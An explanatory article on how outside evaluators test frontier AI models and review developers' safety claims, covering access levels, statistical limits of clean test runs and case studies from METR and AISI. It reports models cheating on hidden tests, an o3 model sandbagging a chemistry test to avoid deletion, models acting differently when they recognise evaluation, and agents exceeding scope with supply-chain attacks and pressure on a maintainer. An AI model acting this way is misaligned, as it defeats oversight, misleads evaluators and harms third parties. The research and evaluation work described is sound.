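# Independent Researchers and Third-Party Evaluators as a Check on AI Companies' Safety Claims

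## Company accounts of safety and who else examines frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train these models, and most of what the public knows about their safety comes from those companies. A developer tests its own model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon, judges whether its safeguards are good enough, and publishes an account of the result. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices, provide a second source of information. They include nonprofits, companies and government bodies, and university researchers do similar work.

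Developers are the default source of information about a model's safety because nobody else has the model before release. They also hold the training records, the incident logs and the knowledge of the staff who dealt with the incidents. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it launched in September 2026, OpenAI describes monitoring that covers everything the model does, including its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts), and an evaluation of the model's behaviour that can block even internal use. Outsiders can learn from the overview that these checks exist, but they can't see the logs unless OpenAI chooses to share them.

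Companies are also the first to publish accounts of their models' safety, usually on launch day. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they make a new frontier model available to others (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The requirement does not apply to models that only the company's own staff use.

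In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a mismatch between access and independence. Companies have inside access, but their statements are less credible because they have a stake in the answer, while outsiders may have no stake but often lack the access to assess the risk. The researchers expect the mismatch to grow because developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or withhold details that would help attackers, and because more capable models may deliberately underperform on tests, making outputs alone a poorer guide to risk.

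### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety measures. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent cards and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety-evaluation sections, including attack testing by several outside organisations, whereas xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk. Across 100 model cards (the older and often shorter form of the same document), technical categories appeared in more than 90%, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. These figures probably make the cards look more thorough than they are, because a topic counts as present even if it gets only a heading and two vague sentences.

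Even a long system card can leave out how the developer got its numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra to track changes in its figures. The hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, was 4.2% in the first version, fell to 2% a few hours later and then returned to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint (saved version of the model), the software around it and the particular run. That may well be true, but Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and did not even state the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot work out how much the rate would vary by chance alone.

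*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) notes that published cards also omit security and safety incidents that the developer has already fixed, and that most leave out the surrounding system, including access controls, isolation, logging and rate limits. Brundage and colleagues add that cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms or without naming them, so readers cannot ask them what they found. SB 53 does little to fill these gaps. A system card satisfies the law if it includes some basic product information and summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes and justifies the redaction. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller reporting standard, starting with chemical and biological tests. Developers would disclose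 what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions.

A risk report is a written, evidence-based argument about how much risk a developer's models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish these reports. Each report must cover what the models can do, the specific ways they might cause harm and the protections in place, and assess the overall risk, including whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic redacts the reports before publishing them, and says it removes information such as details of its training methods and the organisations it works with.

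Such a report also rests on judgements that readers cannot easily retrace. When it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross a capability threshold in its policy, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Outside review could help, and Anthropic says it aims to have it. But according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a British research institute's analysis of the February 2026 version of the policy, an independent third party must review a report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic itself deems the report "significantly redacted". Roughly, a model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research plausibly explains the increase.

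Some risk documents never reach the public. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. The law exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

The third document, the safety framework, is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A framework sets out a company's promises, so it cannot show whether the company kept them. The promises also vary in strength. Anthropic's framework requires a safety roadmap, but Anthropic describes the goals in that roadmap as "not hard commitments".

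Developers also revise their frameworks, and their accounts of a revision can omit much of what changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as disclosed if someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. By that standard, 64% of material changes were undisclosed. The figure drops to 30% under a lenient standard, which requires the account only to name the class of commitment concerned. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers left weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%).

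These figures warrant some caution because Zhu, the sole author, designed the coding scheme and held the hypothesis, a language model did the first pass of the coding, and no second person coded independently. The figures also differ widely, 64% versus 30%, depending on what counts as disclosure. Anthropic has published a full marked-up comparison with every revision since version 2.2, which shows every textual change but not which ones matter, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. California requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification, but Zhu observes that a justification explains why a framework changed and need not list what changed.

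### The outside evaluators

The best-known outside evaluators are small research organisations, mostly nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete on its own, and has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. Apollo Research looks for deception, such as a model hiding its actions from the people overseeing it. Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave. Redwood Research works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. SecureBio tests what models know about biology and whether they refuse dangerous requests.

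Among companies, Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and Vals AI runs benchmarks on professional tasks such as legal and financial work. The consulting firm Accenture is newer to this work. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Accenture staff would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do comparable work. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies' pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out that a state body can also draw on national-security knowledge that private testers lack. The same text, which was published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes the science as too immature for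 an evaluator to certify a system as safe.

University researchers mostly study released models or the companies' published documents, as Zhu does at Oxford, and they need no permission to do so. The field as a whole is small. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

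### Four meanings of independence

Everyone on this list claims to be independent or is called independent by others, but the word covers at least four freedoms: to choose the question, to see the evidence, to publish the answer, and to operate without the developer's money or goodwill. An evaluator may have only some of these.

A developer that chooses what to test can steer attention away from a weak spot without anyone stating a falsehood. AISI says outside evaluators get their legitimacy partly from choosing which risks to examine. In practice, developers keep much of that choice. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Ahead of Astra's launch, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and "select AI safety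 organizations", which leaves the selection to OpenAI. An evaluator may still control its own methods once a developer has engaged it, and SecureBio says it insists on this.

To see the evidence, evaluators need access to the model and, depending on the question, to internals, logs, documents and staff. Most evaluators can only type inputs and read outputs, as any customer can, according to Brundage and colleagues' survey of practice at the end of 2025. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters so it can measure what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards. Evaluators also need time. SecureBio had four business days with Astra before its release, although at least twenty are often necessary according to the standard it follows.

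An evaluator's freedom to publish depends partly on its contract with the developer. Outside assessments usually run under confidential agreements that each developer negotiates separately, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence what comes out of assessments involving non-public information. SecureBio's published rules show one way to limit this influence. SecureBio sends the developer its report in advance so that the company can identify confidential business information, but the company may not remove unfavourable results. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's.

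The last freedom, being able to survive without the developer, depends on more than fees. METR said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. It also disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its use of the companies' products without paying for all the computing power, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator whose reputation rests on early access could be harmed by losing it, even if the developer pays it nothing. Accenture's position is different because another part of Anthropic already works with it to promote the adoption of AI tools by businesses.

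The freedoms conflict with each other, which is probably the central difficulty in the field. Developers control access to unreleased models and internal records, so an evaluator who wants to see more evidence tends to become more dependent on their goodwill. A university group that tests a public model can choose its own questions and publish the results, but it may never see the facts that matter most. Government-funded evaluators don't need developers' money, but in the United States and Britain their access to unreleased models has still depended on the companies' cooperation.

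### Confirming, contradicting and adding

Outside findings can confirm a company's claim, contradict it, or concern something the company never addressed. The Frontier Model Forum uses a related scheme based on the reasons for bringing in an assessor, who may check a developer's own tests, apply different methods to the same question, or supply expertise the developer lacks. These reasons do not determine what the assessor will find.

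Outside evaluators can confirm a company's test score without confirming what readers take it to show. OpenAI's launch post gave Astra a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. Forlini reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, measured 99.9% when the model ran in a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools a model can use to complete its tasks) and 63% in the benchmark's standard one. The foundation's result supported the company's figure, but a reader who took that figure for the model's score under the usual conditions would have been badly misled. Safety tests can also measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biology test whose questions might measure general microbiology rather than the ability to build a weapon. An outsider could reproduce a score on such a test exactly and still not know whether the company's safety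 claim was true.

An outsider can contradict a company only if its claims are specific enough to be wrong, and a model card that omits its test conditions contains few such claims. Outsiders sometimes also need evidence from inside the company. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had inflated scores for its Llama 4 model by publishing results from an internal version. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. In California, evidence that contradicts a company's safety claims can now have legal consequences, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

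Findings that add to a company's account, rather than confirm or refute it, depend most on researchers' freedom to choose the question. Zhu's rate of unannounced changes is one such finding, because no developer had claimed that its changelogs were complete. Testing before release can also compare a company's model with its rivals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models on the same test refuse over 90%. That comparison is useful to readers whether or not it contradicts anything OpenAI had claimed about refusals in biology.

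## Testing a model before release

SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was a pre-deployment evaluation, one done before a model's public release. At that stage a developer can still delay the launch or add safeguards in response to an outsider's findings, but it also controls access and sets the terms. METR tested the same model in June 2026 and published both the terms and its doubts about its own numbers, which makes its evaluation a useful case to follow from start to finish.

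### From invitation to publication

Outsiders test a model before release at the developer's invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work they do. Some run their own tests for a risk such as cyberattack or deception, some review the company's methods, and some are subject experts who try the model on realistic tasks and rate its help. OpenAI chose a review of methods for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The main experiment was to retrain the model for harmful purposes, which takes more computing infrastructure than most outsiders have. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some of the reviewers' recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others. Reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment this way, but they still rely on the developer's results.

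The contract between a company and an outside tester determines much of what the public can later learn. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. They treat the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential, and they require OpenAI's written approval before publication. Testers gain some freedom after launch, because one excerpt exempts academic results from the public version of the technology. However, the definition of a non-public model includes unreleased "versions and snapshots", so a result from an early checkpoint or a copy without safety filters would seem to stay confidential even after launch. Such results are often the most informative about danger.

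The developer then gives evaluators access to a checkpoint, usually through an API, which lets outside software send prompts to a model on the company's servers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one with fewer safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can change so much in the weeks before release that an earlier checkpoint no longer resembles the product.

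Once evaluators have access, they use prompts, tools or training to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and so does weak security testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After more analysis, CAISI combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. CAISI did some of this work after the product's release. If it had run out of time earlier, it might well have reported two dangerous flaws as harmless.

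METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Scoring caused the most trouble in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on its standard harness. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

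METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If the attempts count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

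METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure risks missing a dangerous ability, while counting it as a success risks a false alarm. METR also said that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It had estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

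Despite this uncertainty, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but some of the evidence for it came from OpenAI, whose model METR was checking.

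The developer usually reviews the evaluator's text before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says it had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". When an evaluator says less about its contract, readers can't know whether the developer used such a right to block a conclusion.

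Finally, the findings appear in the developer's system card, in a separate report, or in both. Where they appear affects who reads them. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a software-security company's blog post, notes that OpenAI's system card for Astra described outside tests in which the model attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers. OpenAI left those findings out of the launch announcement, which probably had far more readers.

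### What developers say they allow

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared developers' terms for outside testing using company documents and the developers' survey answers. The table below shows what testers could see and what they could publish. "Helpful-only" models are versions that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

| Developer and model | Access reported | Publication terms reported |
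|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release snapshots, through an API that does not store test content | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; filters off; helpful-only or base model | Free publication of independent tests on the released model; prior approval for pre-release work |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Inputs and outputs, with safety filters off | No independent publication mentioned; Google's experts rate the outputs and write the reports |
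| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model | Evaluators may publish after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, with no limit on queries | Evaluators may publish after release without approval |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned |

These are mostly companies' own statements about models from 2025, and the terms may have changed since. Some of the promises are also hard to check. xAI says its evaluators may publish but does not name them, so outsiders cannot look for their reports or ask why there are none. Z.ai has the most generous publication rule in the table, but the evaluator it named is an academy subordinate to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the freedom to publish without the developer's approval may mean little if the state can block publication.

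OpenAI also makes the final decision about which excerpts from an outside report go into its system cards, although it first shows evaluators its own summary so they can check the facts. According to the survey, outside testing of GPT-5 finished only after the company had deployed the model broadly to its own staff. Testing before public release can therefore come too late to inform decisions about internal use.

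### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

All the access in the table is black-box access, in which testers send inputs to a model and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some internal information or control. For example, testers might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data. White-box access gives testers full access to the model's internals, including activations (the model's internal numerical states as it processes text) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output).

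Charnock and colleagues built a taxonomy around these three depths in January 2026 to specify what "appropriate" access for outside evaluators means in practice. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, calls for such access but does not define it. The taxonomy has three levels, based on the depth of access, how much information the developer shares, and how much time it allows.

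| Level | Model access | Information | Standard in the Code, as the researchers read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" |

The right-hand column is the researchers' interpretation. They acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that using "best practice" techniques does not necessarily satisfy it.

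Although AL1 is called black-box access, it gives the tester checkpoints, a helpful-only version of the model, the chain of thought and at least 20 business days. The tester can also switch off the classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers). The chain of thought helps to distinguish a model that can't do something from one that is refusing or holding back. Testers can still easily miss dangers, because they can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and the result depends on which prompts they think of. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

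Testers can also raise false alarms. If they run a test only a few times, they can mistake lucky successes for a real ability. A tester who knows little about how the company will deploy the model may also overstate the product's danger by testing a version without the filters that would block much of the output the tester saw.

AL2 access, which lets testers see word probabilities and fine-tune the model, reduces both missed abilities and false alarms. Word probabilities let a tester estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for the model to produce one, which makes the estimate less noisy. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, but it can still miss an ability if the tester's training data does not draw it out. It can also create a new kind of false alarm, because an ability that appears only after retraining matters mainly if users can retrain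 the model.

AL3 probably allows the most accurate assessments, because a tester can search the model's internal states for signs of deception that don't appear in its output. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in the activations, such as one that accompanies lying. But a probe may respond to something that merely often occurs alongside lying, or miss a form of deception absent from its training examples. Charnock and colleagues found that the evidence for white-box methods came from openly available models, and that no outside evaluator had yet piloted them on a closed one.

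More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. A full description of the training data will not make a backdoor easy to find through prompts, and a tester with only a few days has little use for extra documents or deeper access. The researchers think developers could offer AL2 now. OpenAI and others have already provided parts of it, including fine-tuning, word probabilities and, for AISI and CAISI, scores from safety classifiers. The main question is whether developers are willing to offer these parts together and routinely.

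### What 300 clean runs rule out

If an evaluator runs a model 300 times on tasks where it could take some forbidden action, and it never does, the 95% upper bound on the action's true rate is still about 1%. When the runs are independent and the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^300. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, and solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099. The rule of three approximates the bound by dividing 3 by the number of runs, which here gives 3/300, or 1%.

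A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 cases in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. The evaluator would need about three million clean runs to lower the bound to one in a million, which is impractical when each run takes hours. The test can also easily miss rare behaviour. Something that happens once in 10,000 uses has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 300 runs, yet it would produce around 100 cases in a million uses.

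Even the 1% bound is optimistic unless several assumptions hold. If the 300 runs are 30 prompts tried ten times each, they are not fully independent, and in the worst case they provide about as much information as 30 runs, which raises the bound to 3/30, or 10%. If the scoring method catches only half the cases, the 1% bound doubles to 2%. The test runs must also be a fair sample of the model's behavior in real use, which is increasingly doubtful.

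### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a tester who relied on disclosure would have missed most cases.

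If a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well when it does, only about 60 of the 300 clean runs provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The bound then rises to 3/60, or 5%, which allows up to 50,000 cases in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs can limit how often it misbehaves elsewhere.

AISI's figures don't imply that Opus 4.6 behaves like this imaginary model, because a model can recognise a test without acting on it. But Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports direct evidence that awareness can change behaviour, from an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. When they removed passages about being in an evaluation, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

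Awareness can also distort tests of ability. O'Brien describes a chemistry test containing a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The same o3 model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, which researchers call sandbagging. The evidence was in its chain of thought, and a tester who saw only the final answers would have concluded that the model was poor at chemistry.

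In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that evaluators need deeper access to models because reading the chain of thought reveals a model's awareness of being tested only when the model writes it down. In an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found verbalised awareness at a rate of 0.8% and unverbalised awareness, detected through the model's internal states, at 6.5%. A different Anthropic technique, which turns internal states into plain-language explanations, showed signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume awareness is always present and affects any black-box result.

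Apollo asks developers to give outside testers the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning access, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also asks for steerable endpoints, which are versions of a model that let the tester suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Anthropic suppressed such signals in its own testing of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Finally, Apollo asks that outside testers get access equivalent to whatever a developer's internal testers use, unless the developer can show that the outside testers don't need it.

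Apollo tests models for deception, so it has an interest in getting better tools. Still, the case for giving outside testers the same access as developers is hard to argue against on scientific grounds. A developer that needed steering to trust its own results can hardly present results an outsider obtained without steering as equally good evidence. The claim that white-box access solves the problem is weaker. The figures of 6.5% and 16% come from different methods, and a tester can't say how accurate either is without knowing the true rate. Suppressing one internal signal may also disturb others, so the steering itself could cause some of a steered model's bad behaviour.

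METR ran into a related difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents and that the company had reported them. But METR said it could become more worried if future models did this much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

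### Security objections to deeper access

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving outside evaluators access to their models. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the product itself. More limited access can also reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to words can work out details of its architecture, and that an evaluator with several clients could unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another.

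*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses a matrix to compare types of access by risks such as model theft, accidental exposure and the theft of a tester's login details. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, in a project supported by Google. The ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk, because an attacker could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. Read access to the internals is rated high risk for theft. Ordinary querying is rated medium, because someone could train a copy on the model's answers.

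In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to the files of its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong argument against handing over a model's files, but a weaker one against letting testers examine a model that stays on the developer's servers.

RUSI's proposals mostly follow that distinction. On the technical side, developers would keep model weights in secure enclaves, which are isolated computing environments from which testers can't export data, and logins would expire automatically. Procedures would include vetting testers, limiting each one's access to what the task needs, and reviewing session logs. Contracts would require testers to destroy data afterwards and report breaches. Hurel and colleagues also want a shared vocabulary and common standards, so that developers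 and evaluators don't have to settle these points again each time.

The risk ratings draw on published research and consultations with 39 experts, and the researchers call them indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real incidents the researchers cite did not involve evaluators. The controls look convincing against the theft of weights but less so against the spread of know-how, which testers can take with them without copying a file.

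Session logs can help a developer spot a thief, but they also reveal exactly how the evaluator tests, and the developer could use that to train the next model to pass. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, the Code of Practice bars developers from undermining outside evaluations by storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. A workable arrangement would have to specify what the developer's security staff may see and keep that information from the people who train the models.

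### AISI's tests of 2026

In one of its three notable cyber tests in 2026, AISI tested seven models between 25 and 28 July on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

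AISI had opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. The public can't use the models in that configuration. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, while AISI says it had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering.

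The overall rate was 10 in 122 runs, but it varied widely between models. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or about 3%, since its two actions came from a single run. The other five models had no cases in 44 runs between them. By the rule of three, that is compatible with an average rate of up to about 7%, and each model had too few runs to support much of a conclusion on its own. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

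The result AISI published in September came from a simulation that touched no live systems. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, again with the cyber classifiers off, to see whether the model would attack software outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through software the target relies on) in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

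Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. It often requested permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may have behaved differently after spotting signs that its surroundings weren't real. This could bias the rate in either direction, since a model that suspects a test might behave better than usual or might attack more freely because it expects no real victims.

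OpenAI, by contrast, says in its system card that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Both results can be true, because OpenAI simulated everyday work inside the company, whereas AISI removed a safeguard and tested for the kind of failure that earlier incidents had exposed. But "better aligned" is too broad a claim, since Astra may well cause fewer problems in routine coding and still be more likely than its predecessor to exceed its authorised scope in a difficult cyber task.

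In December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

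Some of the conditions made the models look more dangerous than they would be against a real company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, one set of Windows protections was off, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. AISI nevertheless called the results a minimum, saying that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve them.

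*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier assessment by the commercial cybersecurity evaluator Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later watched the same model take over a network that AISI had built to be difficult to attack. Irregular was not necessarily wrong, because the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened" and AISI's configuration error helped the model. But Irregular's negative finding applied only to the targets and methods it had used, and a reader who took it as a limit on the model's abilities would have been too confident.

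## Checking a company's written safety argument

Evaluators who test a model produce their own evidence, but someone who reviews a risk report relies on the developer for the argument and most of the evidence. To judge whether the conclusion follows, the reviewer breaks the argument into claims, checks each one against its evidence, asks for whatever is missing, and looks for other interpretations of the same facts. A review can cover questions that testing the model can't settle alone, such as whether a company would notice a model tampering with its research.

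METR published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, all of them about Anthropic's reports. In the first three, it graded each major claim separately on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion.

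### The sabotage reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by planting flaws in safety research. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". In support, they argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

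METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

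The checklist exposed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The mistake mattered because Anthropic's case relied partly on monitors that would catch bad reasoning in the chain of thought, and a model penalised for writing down such reasoning may learn to stop writing it down.

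METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals "instinctually", without spelling out a plan that a monitor could read. The published review listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between drafts, so the published text understates the review's effect.

Anthropic reached nearly the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, rating the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions "very low but not negligible". For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), the company shared five passages redacted from the public version of its report, another internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with the conclusion, but said its confidence depended partly on the public having already used the model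 for weeks without a major incident.

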